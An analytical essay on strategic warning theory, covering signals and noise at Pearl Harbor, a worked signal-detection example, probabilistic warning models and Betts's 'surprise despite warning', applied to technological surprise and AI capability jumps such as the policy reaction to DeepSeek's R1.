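# Signals and noise in strategic warning, applied to technological surprise and AI capability jumps

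## What warning, signals, noise and surprise mean

Strategic warning is intelligence work that tries to alert a government to a growing danger while there is still time to change policy or preparations. The field grew out of the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, in December 1941, after which the United States built its present intelligence agencies and began to treat warning as a separate discipline. Proctor (2024), a former senior analyst in the US Defense Department's warning network, surveys the literature in *The Warning Renaissance*. Most of the case studies concern surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. More recently, American scholars and advisory bodies have applied the same vocabulary to technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), where there may be no attack and no enemy.

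In strategic warning, a signal is evidence that points to the event that actually happens. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points to events that do not happen. Both definitions depend on the outcome, which the analyst does not yet know. A report of troops massing at a border is a signal if they invade and noise if they go home after an exercise, but the report looks the same in both cases when it arrives. Attackers can exploit this, as Russia did when it made its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine look like training (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Hoover Institution).

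Analysts try to get around the problem with indicators, which are observable signs chosen in advance because they should change before the event. Proctor finds that most writers want an indicator to be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is probably the hardest to achieve, since an analyst learns very little from a sign that also precedes every harmless exercise. Professionals also disagree about what a clear sign would be. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College, describes a group of military planners who argued for more than ninety minutes over what "unambiguous warning" of war means and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

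### From collection to action

A warning is useful only if someone collects the evidence, someone analyses it, and the analyst communicates the result to a person with the power to act. That person must then believe it, decide what to do, and finish acting before the event. The CIA has called this sequence a "fragile chain of warning", because a break at any step can lead to failure. John Gentry, a scholar of intelligence, adds a planning step at the start, in which collectors and policymakers work out what to look for. Proctor suspects that this step may determine whether anyone recognises weak signals at all.

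Collection fails when the other side hides its work well enough. Analysis failed before the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam, when American analysts saw the Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. Communication failed before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when legal and cultural barriers kept the agencies that watched foreign threats and the domestic police agencies from sharing what they had in time. Warnings can also fail because leaders don't believe them, as in a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser: "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Before Covid-19, leaders received many warnings of a global pandemic, but they were busy with current events and thought one improbable.

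Action can fail simply because it takes too long. In 2009 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the report of a symposium on technical intelligence. Intelligence producers at the symposium estimated that most of their resources went to covering the next five years, while the procurement cycle for a major new weapon system took about twenty. Even if a five-year warning were accurate and believed at once, it would come about fifteen years too late for anyone who needed a new system to respond.

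Some arithmetic shows why the CIA's word "fragile" is fair. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Making one step perfect, such as collection, would raise that only to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. These numbers are not estimates, because real steps are not independent and evidence can reach a leader by more than one route. But the example suggests why an investigator can nearly always find a failed step after a disaster, and why fixing that step may help less than the investigator hopes.

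People in the field disagree about where the analyst's responsibility ends. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote *Warning Intelligence* (1987) after thirty years as a strategic warning analyst for the Defense Department, held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows he has been warned. Most later writers add that a warning succeeds only if it persuades. The Defense Department's own warning handbook defines a good warning more narrowly, as one that enables a decision, even a decision to do nothing. Requiring persuasion is difficult because Western intelligence services are supposed to stay out of policy, and an analyst whose success depends on getting a government to act is, in practice, recommending that it act.

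### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a danger is building, early enough to change policy or preparations. Tactical warning is notice that a particular event is imminent or under way, with its place or time. The distinction was sharp in the Cold War because the danger was a Soviet nuclear strike. Warning before a launch was strategic, and warning between launch and impact was tactical. Jack Davis of the CIA later distinguished the two by breadth. In his account, strategic warning helps officials choose which of many plausible dangers to prepare for before any specific sign has appeared.

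Since then, definitions have multiplied. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, lists writers who put strategic warning at six months to two years before the event, others who say "months to years", and others who define it by the seniority of the official who receives it. He would drop both "strategic" and "tactical". He argues that an agency that defines its job as dangers six months to two years away has an excuse to ignore everything else, and that a threat can be missed as it develops and passes from one office's responsibility to another's. This is a reasonable complaint about bureaucracies, but the distinction is still hard to do without, because much of the argument about surprise is over whether general notice is ever enough to make a government act, or whether it needs a date and a place.

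Proctor's remarks on lead time suggest that a warning is "early enough" if the person who receives it still has time to do something useful. Warning of a military attack, and the response to it, may play out over months, whereas responding to a new technology may require research, investment and budget decisions years ahead. Six months' notice of an invasion may be ample for moving troops, but the same notice of a technology that a country would need a decade to match is already late.

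Warning can also come too soon. A source that raises false alarms loses its listeners' trust, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. But an analyst who waits for certainty may warn too late. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis paper, treats this as a choice between alerting the decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. The right choice depends partly on the prior, the probability the analyst gave to an attack before the new evidence came in.

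### Capability, intention and preparation

Military intelligence traditionally treats a threat as a combination of capability, what an adversary is able to do, and intention, what it means to do. A government can get one right and the other wrong. When the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, it already knew that the Soviet Union had such missiles, but was shocked that Moscow had dared to put them there. In 2002 it misjudged capability instead. American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction, relying on Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons and his obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence that it had.

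Another problem with intentions is that they may not exist yet. A US government task force on warning observed in 1992 that analysts cannot easily anticipate a decision that the foreign leader has not made. No amount of collection would turn up a signal of such a decision. Michael Handel, who also studied technology in war, concluded that it is always safer to plan against what an enemy can do than against what it seems to intend. But enemies can do many things, and no government can prepare for all of them.

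Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a new technology can upset a government's plans without anyone intending it to. Proctor similarly criticizes the old formula for assuming a leader who controls what happens, since many modern shocks have no such leader.

The difference between being uninformed and being unprepared also matters. A government is uninformed if the evidence, or the right reading of it, never reached the people in charge, and unprepared if it did not do what the danger called for, whatever it knew. In 1941 American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages, yet Washington was not ready for the attack on Pearl Harbor. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined why in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the field's best-known book.

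Some definitions of surprise require a mistaken belief, while others require only a lack of preparation. Ariel Levite, whom Proctor quotes, defines surprise as the moment someone suddenly discovers that his picture of the threat was wrong. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report written for the US Army, similarly describes a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. Langan Riekhof and Lin count a decision-maker as surprised if a development finds him unprepared. A minister who fully expects a pandemic but buys no masks is surprised on their definition but not on Levite's, since his beliefs were correct. The choice of definition matters for remedies, because better analysis can correct a false belief but would not help this minister, who already expected the pandemic.

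### Four types of technological surprise

Technological surprise, in the sense that is most useful here, is being unprepared for the existence, timing, use or spread of a technology. The participants in the 2009 symposium found that there was no standard definition. What they had was a list of four types from their sponsor, the warning office of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and the committee behind the 2026 report adopted the same list:

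- A major breakthrough in science or engineering, which is rare. The 2026 report gives the example of stealth aircraft, which the United States developed from the 1970s to evade Soviet radar.
- The revelation of another party's secret progress. At the end of the Cold War the United States learned that the Soviet Union had gone on producing biological agents after promising to stop.
- Progress that comes faster than expected, often because somebody has transferred technology. The symposium's example was North Korea's nuclear programme.
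- A new use of available technology, such as the airliners that hijackers turned into weapons on 11 September 2001.

The types overlap. Stealth was a breakthrough, but it came out of a highly classified programme, so to Moscow it was equally a secret revealed. The list is more useful as a guide to what the defender should have been doing than as a classification. The 2026 committee thought research investment was best suited to breakthroughs and unexpected speed. A hidden programme presumably calls for spies and inspectors. New uses need no special expertise, according to the symposium report, only the creativity to combine what is already available, so watching laboratories would miss them.

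A technological surprise may also not happen at a clear moment. People notice a bombing at once, but a victim of identity theft may not find out for months or years. The symposium participants distinguished four points at which someone might recognise a surprise: when the technology is developed, when an adversary decides on a hostile act, when the adversary uses the technology, and when the target discovers the use. They thought the delay between use and discovery was growing, particularly in computer networks.

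Langan Riekhof and Lin call a technological surprise strategic when it invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a whole domain and requires a major response. They concede that this leaves the label partly up to policymakers, whose reaction helps make the event strategic. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in 1957, did nothing that Americans had thought impossible, but within a year it led to a new federal research agency, the forerunner of today's DARPA.

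### What counts as an AI capability jump

An AI capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger or faster than the recent trend implied. Identifying one therefore requires a measure and a trend. If the best score on a test has risen ten points a year for three years, another ten points in the fourth year is not a jump, though it may surprise someone who hadn't seen the earlier scores. A rise of twenty-five points in six months would be a jump, since it is five times the expected pace. How far progress must exceed the trend to count as a jump is a matter of judgment, as is the choice of test.

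A jump could happen in any of the DIA's four ways: a new training method, the unveiling of a system that a laboratory had kept to itself, unusually fast ordinary progress, or users connecting existing models to new tools. The last counts as a jump only if "what AI systems can do" covers the model together with its tools, rather than the model alone.

Whether a jump surprises anyone is a separate question, and the answer differs by group. Developers usually see test results for their own systems before anyone else, though they too may learn what a system can do only by testing it. Outside specialists read the papers and try the released models, but they cannot see what a company holds back. Officials depend on both groups and on every step from collecting information to acting on it. The public mostly finds out from products and the news.

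Langan Riekhof and Lin report that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, shocked the American policy community, which had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale, but did not shock most AI researchers. They blame too little contact between officials and the researchers who had a more accurate picture. Participants in the 2009 symposium had made a similar complaint, that companies and universities did not generally share what they knew about threatening technology with intelligence analysts. Langan Riekhof and Lin's diagnosis is plausible, but they made it after the fact, when it was easy to see which publications had mattered.

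R1 also shows why a jump and a surprise need separate names. It overturned a belief about who could build such a system and with what chips. It looked like a jump compared with the trend American officials had assumed for China, but it was not necessarily one compared with the trend of the best AI systems anywhere.

### Four positions on why surprise happens

Wohlstetter explained Pearl Harbor by saying that true signals of the attack were present but buried among misleading ones. Another school, summed up by Richard Betts's phrase "surprise despite warning," holds that warnings often reach leaders, who discount them. Betts and Handel have both defended a third position, that surprise is inevitable, though better intelligence can make it rarer. Erik Dahl argues that governments can prevent surprise if the warning is detailed enough to act on and leaders have receptivity, meaning they are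 ready to hear a warning and act on it.

These positions are not mutually exclusive, and Betts holds two of them. They differ on facts as much as on remedies. One disagreement is whether the true signals stood out before the event or only to historians who already knew where to look. Another is whether a leader who sets a warning aside is at fault or is reacting sensibly to earlier false alarms. A third is whether, if some failures are bound to happen, reform can make them rare enough to rely on warning, or whether the money would be better spent preparing for warning to fail. It is also unclear how far a theory about enemies who plan attacks in secret applies to a technology that many firms are developing at once, partly in public. With AI, the dispute is over whether anyone could tell a capability jump from a false alarm in time, and whether officials would believe the person who did.

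## True signals lost among false ones: Wohlstetter

Wohlstetter finished *Pearl Harbor*, which blames the disaster partly on excessive secrecy, about five years before it was published. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, the National Security Agency, which runs American codebreaking, barred publication until the Kennedy administration reviewed the manuscript and found nothing to object to, since she had used only public documents. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) reports that for a while she was not allowed to read her own research.

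In less than two hours on the morning of Sunday 7 December 1941, more than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked Oahu and the fleet in its harbour. The congressional Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) counted 3,435 American casualties, 188 aircraft lost or badly damaged, and eight battleships sunk or badly damaged. Japan lost 29 planes, five midget submarines and fewer than a hundred people. American officials had for weeks expected war with Japan. Wohlstetter wanted to know why so much evidence of war never led to a warning about Hawaii.

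### What Washington and Hawaii each knew

The best American source was decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Codebreakers in Washington could read Purple, their name for the code Japan used for its most important diplomatic traffic. The president, the State Department and the Navy's leaders saw the results every day, but commanders in Hawaii did not. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a section of the report of the Navy's Hewitt inquiry, traces who received what. The codebreaking unit at Pearl Harbor was ordered to concentrate on Japanese naval codes, which the Navy could not yet read, so it relied on traffic analysis, estimating where ships were from the pattern of their radio transmissions. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, depended for diplomatic news on whatever Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations in Washington,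 chose to pass on.

On 5 November the Navy translated an order from Tokyo telling its ambassador in Washington to have an agreement signed by the 25th. On 22 November the Army translated an extension to the 29th, after which, Tokyo told its ambassadors, "things are automatically going to happen." The deadline was good evidence that Japan would do something drastic, but it pointed to Pearl Harbor only in hindsight. At the time it would have fitted an invasion of Malaya, Thailand or the Dutch East Indies just as well, or a breach of relations without an attack on Americans. Reading more of these messages would not have revealed the target, because Tokyo had not told the ambassadors what it was and wrote to them that its reasons for the date were beyond their ability to guess.

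The message that later caused most argument was sent on 24 September, when Toyoda (1941), the Japanese foreign minister, asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. He particularly wanted to know about ships tied up at wharves and buoys, and whether two or more were lying side by side at the same wharf. *Pearl Harbor: Why, How, Fleet Salvage and Final Appraisal*, a history of the attack and the salvage, records that Tokyo collected such reports from other Pacific ports too. In the first half of November American translators worked through similar traffic about Manila and Seattle, and the Japanese naval staff's questions about Manila ranged wider, covering airfields, types of aircraft and army equipment. An officer could take the Honolulu request for a tidier form of ordinary spying, and Toyoda had even invited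 the consul to abbreviate as much as he liked. The request could also have been groundwork for sabotage or an attempt to judge how quickly the fleet could put to sea, though it is hard to read now as anything but a bombing plan.

On 27 November both services sent Hawaii their strongest warnings. Stark told Kimmel to consider his message a war warning and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days. He listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand or the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, and possibly Borneo. The Army told General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Both officers could reasonably conclude that war was about to start several thousand miles to their west. Short thought the danger on Oahu was sabotage, which other dispatches had mentioned, and told Washington what he had done about it. The Joint Committee faulted Washington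 for not following up on his reply. His aircraft were on four hours' notice when the Japanese attacked, according to the findings reported in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*.

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later argued that Short had needed to know only that war threatened and that it might begin at any moment, and that he had been told both. Stimson has a point about duty, since a commander does not need a warning to name his post before he guards it. But the evidence Short had amounted to strategic warning. Commanders in Hawaii knew that a danger was building, but nobody had told them it was coming there.

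The last radio signals that Americans attributed to the Japanese carrier force came on 26 November. On 1 December the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. This was reasonable, because ships in port have little need of long-range radio, but ships crossing an ocean in secret also keep quiet. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines sent reports such as "No indications of any movement any Fleet units," which may have meant only that they could not tell whether the fleet had moved, but would have looked like good news to a busy reader.

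A few more signs came in the last hours. Washington decrypted an order for the Japanese ambassadors to deliver their government's reply at exactly one o'clock in the afternoon, which was half past seven in the morning in Honolulu and the middle of the night in Malaya and the Philippines, a natural time for landings. At about half past six, Hawaiian time, an American destroyer attacked a submarine outside the harbour, and its report reached a naval watch officer at 7:12. Kimmel later said that he had wanted confirmation because false submarine reports were common. The Navy did not tell Short. From 7:02 two Army radar operators on Oahu plotted unusual air activity approaching the island, and the officer who took their report assumed the planes were American, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. His assumption was reasonable because a flight of American bombers was due from California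 that morning.

Hawaii had also been through alerts before. In June 1940 the War Department put the Army there on full alert against a raid from across the Pacific, and no raid came. On 16 October 1941 Stark warned his commanders that war between Japan and Russia was a "strong possibility" and that a Japanese attack on the United States and Britain was a lesser one. Kimmel sent submarines and patrol planes to the outlying islands, and again no attack came. On 17 October Stark wrote to him that he did not personally believe the Japanese would attack, and that he had toned the warning down before sending it. On 24 November Stark warned of a surprise move in any direction, including against the Philippines or Guam, and the war warning followed three days later.

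### Why the pieces did not add up

Wohlstetter argued that officials were reading each report against several possible Japanese moves at once. Japan might advance south, strike into Siberia or, until the last days, still make a bargain with Washington. Nearly every clue that fitted an attack on Hawaii fitted one of these as well or better. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965), an article comparing 1941 with the Cuban missile crisis, she added that a signal is especially hard to hear when one is listening for the wrong one, and that having plenty of information may make this worse.

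People listen for what they expect, and Americans expected Japan to strike somewhere other than Hawaii. In July 1941 Army intelligence listed five places that the Japanese carriers might help to conquer, and Hawaii was not among them. On 6 December Roosevelt wrote to the emperor of Japan about the fears of people in the Philippines, the East Indies, Malaya and Thailand, in a message reprinted in Jewell's *Some Files Relevant To The Japanese Attack On Pearl Harbor*. *The First Weeks of War, 7-26 December*, a chapter of the Army's official history, describes American attention as fixed on the Philippines and Southeast Asia. In a CIA study, A. R. Northridge looked at what national stereotypes and wishful thinking had contributed to the pre-war estimates.

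The Army and Navy had a fairly exact description of such an attack on file. In March 1941 the air commanders in Hawaii, Major General Martin and Rear Admiral Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might reach the islands without warning from intelligence, and that a successful raid might cripple American operations in the western Pacific for a long time. Martin argued in August that the defenders would have to find the carriers before they launched their planes. But few people gave this possibility much weight when the daily reports came in.

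The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, called this a "poverty of expectations." In extracts on the business blog SKMurphy (2018), he explains that a contingency planners have not seriously considered looks strange, that they take what looks strange to be improbable, and that they see no need to consider what is improbable. This reasoning is circular and uses no evidence. Schelling thought the long shot was Japan's decision to go to war with the United States, and that once Japan had made it, the attack was not even a wild gamble.

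In his foreword, Schelling does not quite agree with Wohlstetter. Her metaphor suggests a listener straining to pick out a faint sound, whereas he blamed strategic analysis more than warning, and saw more danger in expecting too few things than in reading signals badly. Noise would be a reason to hire analysts and buy better receivers, while poor expectation would be a reason to make planners work through dangers they find odd. Martin and Bellinger did work through the odd danger in their paper, and it changed rather little, which suggests that even this may not be enough.

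In Wohlstetter's account, expectations also depended on how the two sides judged each other. How an analyst reads a troop movement depends on how much risk he thinks the enemy will accept. That depends in turn on what the enemy believes the risks to be, and therefore on how the enemy judges the analyst's own government. She thought the Americans had underestimated the risks Japan would take in 1941, while Japan had underestimated how willing the United States was to respond. An error at any level of this reasoning makes a true report look implausible.

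The Americans kept the Purple decrypts secret because the Japanese would have changed the cipher if they had learned it was being read. A few people in Washington read the decrypts and handed them back, so hardly anyone could compare one week's messages with another's. Nobody can know what would have happened if every headquarters in the Pacific had received copies. But the Joint Committee concluded that officials should not restrict secrets so tightly that it harms the organisation's work, and that when in doubt about informing an outpost, they should send it the information.

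Some of the separation had nothing to do with codes. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* describes the Army investigating board's finding that around 25 November intelligence sources had placed a large part of the Japanese fleet in the Marshall Islands, southwest of Hawaii, and that the Navy had not told Short. This intelligence is hard to classify as signal or noise. It was noise as a guide to where the attack would come from, because the attacking carriers were far to the north, but it might have frightened Short into taking the right precautions.

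Delay did further damage. The Army translated Toyoda's September request on 9 October, fifteen days after he sent it. The intercept travelled to Washington partly by sea, because flights were infrequent, and then waited while a short-handed staff did other work. Other intercepts about Hawaii's defences were not translated until after the attack. A last warning that the Army chief of staff sent on the morning of 7 December also reached Short too late. The translators could have reduced the delay by starting with the messages that mattered, but they could not identify those messages without translating them.

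Wohlstetter pointed out another difficulty, which is inherent in predicting attacks rather than the fault of any office. Analysts predict an attack from moves that the enemy can nearly always reverse. Tokyo could have recalled its carriers if the Americans had signed an agreement, so for much of the voyage an analyst would have been wrong to call an attack on Hawaii certain. She thought this made analysts' reluctance to commit themselves understandable.

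Michael Handel later sorted noise by whether it comes from the opponent, the international setting, or one's own side. Pearl Harbor had all three. Japan kept its carriers under radio silence and its ambassadors talking after it had given up on the talks. The war in Europe made a Japanese attack on Russia look likely, and it meant American intelligence had to watch the Atlantic as well as the Pacific. Americans produced the rest themselves, including the bomber flight that gave the radar contact an innocent explanation. The classification is useful because a government can do little about the first two kinds of noise but can reduce the third, for example by telling its radar officers what its own planes are doing.

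When Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, the defenders again had plenty of information. Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that the amount of information does not necessarily have a direct effect on whether surprise can be prevented. Wohlstetter had hinted at this, but to see when it is true, we need to define the amount of noise more exactly than either of them did.

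### The arithmetic of an alarm

Wohlstetter was writing history, and she used "signal" and "noise" without thresholds, hit rates or formulas. Those come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the early 1950s for problems such as deciding whether a trace on a radar screen is an aircraft. Below is the simplest version of that theory, with invented numbers.

Suppose an analyst can sum up each month's evidence in a single number, x. In quiet months, x follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a month before an attack, x follows a curve of the same shape centred on a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"). The two curves overlap, so a reading of 1.5 might come from either kind of month. The value of d′ measures how far apart the curves are, and therefore how well the evidence can distinguish the two kinds of month. If d′ is 0, the evidence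 looks the same whether or not an attack is coming.

The analyst also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Let p be the prior probability of an attack, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Silence risks a miss and an alarm risks being false, so she should raise the alarm when the expected cost of silence is the greater. That happens when the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if an attack is coming divided by its probability if not, satisfies

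likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If p is 1%, d′ is 1, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/50, or 1.98. To justify a warning, the evidence has to be about twice as probable before an attack as in a quiet month.

For these two curves the likelihood ratio equals e raised to the power (d′x − d′²/2). Setting that equal to 1.98 and solving gives x = 1.18, so the analyst raises the alarm when the month's reading is above 1.18. Readings exceed that level in about 43% of dangerous months, those just before an attack (the hit rate), and in about 12% of quiet months (the false-alarm rate). Since there are 99 quiet months for every dangerous one, false alarms outnumber true ones by about 27 to 1, which is (99 × 0.118) / 0.427.

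This is the best possible rule for an analyst with such weak evidence and those losses from misses and false alarms. She will still miss more than half of all attacks, and on average she will give one correct warning and 27 false ones in about twenty years. Her listeners will probably conclude that she is bad at her job. But if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the rule reduces her expected loss by about a fifth, from 0.5 a month if she never raised an alarm to about 0.40.

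What changes the picture is d′. The table keeps the same prior and the same costs.

| d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 5% | 40 |
| 1 | 43% | 12% | 27 |
| 2 | 74% | 9% | 12 |
| 3 | 90% | 4% | 5 |

More data will improve these figures only if it raises d′. Suppose an analyst has four sources, each with a d′ of 1 and with independent errors. Averaging them cancels some of the error and gives a combined d′ of √4, or 2. But sources often share errors, for example because they repeat the same rumour. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 0.5, four sources together have a d′ of only about 1.26, and adding more could never raise it above about 1.41.

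Useless sources can do harm. Suppose that three of the four contain no information about an attack. An analyst who knew which three would ignore them and keep her d′ of 1. One who couldn't tell, and who added all four together with equal weight, would have a d′ of 0.5, worse than before the extra material arrived. I think this is the most useful way to read Wohlstetter's remark about embarrassing riches. Additional reports do not in themselves hide a signal, but they do when the reader cannot tell how informative each one is. People in Washington were in that position with their pile of consular reports from half a dozen ports.

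Toyoda's request can be treated in the same way. Its value as evidence depends on how many times more likely such a message was if Japan meant to attack Pearl Harbor than if it did not. If Tokyo asked for much the same thing wherever American warships lay, the ratio is close to 1 and a faster translation would have achieved little. If the five-part division was unusual, the ratio could be large. Hindsight bias makes people too confident about whether a reader could have seen this before December, and some later writers have denied that there were any good signals to find.

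The prior in the formula also represents expectation. If p falls from 1% to 0.1% and nothing else changes, the threshold rises from 1.98 to about 20, and the hit rate falls from 43% to 0.6%. The evidence is as good as before, but the analyst now needs so much of it that an attack would almost never set off the alarm. Expectations can therefore suppress true signals without anyone being careless, and there is nothing wrong with this if the prior is accurate. Schelling complained that the low prior for an attack on Hawaii came from unfamiliarity, which the formula does not correct.

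### Applying probability to Pearl Harbor

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell tried to do this calculation for the real case. They imagine an analyst in the Navy's War Plans Division, starting on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack. Every twelve hours she updates her probabilities for where the Japanese carriers are and which of six targets they are heading for, then decides whether to alert her superiors. Waiting has some value, because the Americans wanted war to come as late as possible, but an alert too late for the defenders to respond counts as a miss.

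The researchers based the priors on their reading of what American officials wrote at the time, putting Manila Bay at 55.3% and Oahu at 6.2%. After the breakdown of diplomacy on 24 November and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming, Manila Bay rises to 85.5% and Oahu to 9.5%. Manila was about nine times as likely as Oahu both before and after the news. On these figures, which illustrate Wohlstetter's problem of competing hypotheses, the most alarming reports of late November were good evidence that Japan would strike at American forces, but no evidence about whether it would do so in the Philippines or in Hawaii.

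Blum and Paté-Cornell compare the carriers' radio silence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. They assign a probability of 0.8 to silence if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean out of range of any target, 0.5 if they were near a target, and 0.2 if they were near China or in the Mandates, the Japanese-held Pacific islands where American analysts were used to a great deal of radio chatter. Silence was therefore evidence against several locations, and it fitted the Office of Naval Intelligence's conclusion that the carriers were at home. But because silence was equally likely in home waters and on the open ocean, a single silent period could not distinguish a fleet in port from one halfway to Hawaii, which was the distinction that mattered most.

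The silence helped a little as the days passed, because a fleet bound for Manila should already have been close to the Philippines, where silence was less likely. The probability of an attack on Manila Bay gradually fell, and that of an attack on Oahu rose slightly. On 6 December, the model's probability of an attack on Oahu within the next seven days was still only 2.5%. Even an ideal reasoner with those priors would not have expected the attack that came the following morning.

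Nevertheless, the model's recommendation on 2 December is an alert for Oahu, although its probability of an attack there was then too small to show on the graph. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the cost of an alert for Oahu at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of an attack without warning. At that ratio, almost any possibility is worth an alert once there is only just time to respond. They concede that the records don't contain these costs, which rest only on their own "sense of history", and they call the exercise illustrative. I don't think the date shows that the attack was detectable. An alert interfered with training, and a fleet can't stay on alert for every danger with a probability of a fraction of one percent. If an alert cost much more than they assumed, the recommendation might well come later or disappear.

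The exercise is more persuasive about risk. Analysts in 1941 tended to report the most likely target, which was not Hawaii, but decision-makers also need to know about unlikely disasters. Blum and Paté-Cornell suggest that on 5 December, a half-percent chance of an attack on the fleet within four days might have been worth acting on, if the commanders had thought the drawbacks of sending the ships to sea were small enough. None of the real reports gave them an estimate in that form.

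The model is subject to the same kind of problem it studies. It needed some 14,000 probability assessments, most of them filled in by rule, and it carried an error in the priors through every later step. Ten days of silence could not offset the high initial probability assigned to Manila. When the researchers gave all the targets equal priors instead, the probability of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December fell from 0.71 to 0.16. The user cannot learn from the model which priors are right. The model can also give alerts only for crises that somebody has already written into it, and it includes Oahu because two researchers who knew about Pearl Harbor added it to the Army's list of five.

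## Warnings heard and discounted: Betts and Kam

Wohlstetter explained why nobody in 1941 put together a warning about Hawaii. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, thought that before most surprise attacks somebody did put a warning together, and that leaders heard it and waited. His 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders rather than on analysts who had missed something. He wrote that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so an intelligence failure is usually a policy failure as well. He argued separately that reform cannot eliminate such failures.

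Betts gave the argument its name two years later in "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980). Most major wars since 1939 had begun with a surprise attack, and in most of them the victim had substantial evidence beforehand. Betts thought that scholars had concentrated on collecting better intelligence, although getting governments to respond to the intelligence they had was harder. He also thought they had treated surprise as all or nothing, when a victim may be partly prepared, and had built theories on single disasters instead of comparing several. His book *Surprise Attack* (1982) compared cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. The publisher's summary calls the warnings in these cases "unmistakable", which is stronger than the argument needs and hard to reconcile with so many different governments misreading them.

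### Why leaders wait

Leaders discount warnings partly because the evidence nearly always leaves room for delay. Grabo observed that intelligence services rarely issue a single, final warning. They send a series of reports, each a little more worrying than the last. A leader can reasonably ask to see the next report before deciding, and waiting one more day always seems to carry little risk. But the days just before an attack may bring no better evidence than the weeks before, and may even bring less, because an army often finishes its most visible deployments early and then stays in place while supplies catch up.

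Acting on a warning is also expensive and can be dangerous. Mobilisation takes people away from their jobs and frightens the public. Grabo added that a large alert might deter an undecided enemy or provoke him to strike first. Stalin feared the latter in 1941, when he avoided "provocative" measures on the Soviet border while Germany prepared to invade. Grabo thought that a government might reasonably worry more about provoking a nuclear war than about being surprised by one.

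Leaders may also find it hard to believe that the adversary would be so rash. Analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption, made without good evidence about foreign leaders, that they will calculate as we would. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Germany and France did not expect the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. This mistake is especially easy to make about a weaker enemy. An attack that cannot succeed militarily looks irrational to the stronger side, but the weaker side may only want to start a crisis that forces others to negotiate.

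Finally, a warning can threaten a policy to which the leader is already committed. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites three scholars, Borer, Twining and Burkett, who think American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In their view, presidents and defence officials failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing policies that the warnings contradicted. Others blame the analysts for the failure over Tet, but the mechanism is plausible. A president who has told the public that a war is going well has to retract that before he can prepare for a major enemy offensive.

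Ukraine in 2022 is the best recent support for Betts's argument, because the warning was early, public and right. A former American intelligence officer writes in The Cipher Brief that the most consequential sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after Russian forces had crossed the border. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, writes that Ukraine's leaders chose to disregard the warning, even though the United States and Britain had given them the planned date of the invasion.

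The former officer was by then running intelligence for a large company, and he reports that the company took the same warning seriously and moved its people before the invasion. He concludes that the fault lies with those who receive intelligence rather than those who produce it, which is what one would expect a producer to conclude. His comparison also suggests another explanation. A company can move its staff at modest cost, bring them back if nothing happens, and provoke nobody. Western governments had a harder choice, because sanctions imposed before the invasion could no longer serve as a threat to deter it.

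### How a conception outlives the evidence

Ephraim Kam, a former senior analyst in Israel's Ministry of Defense, asked why the people who interpret warnings hold on to a mistaken view for so long. His *Surprise Attack: The Victim's Perspective* (1988) draws on eleven attacks, from the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940 to the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Like Levite, he tied surprise to a mistaken expectation, which he traced from individual analysts through small groups and organisations to analysts' dealings with decision-makers. He thought individual analysts' errors mattered most.

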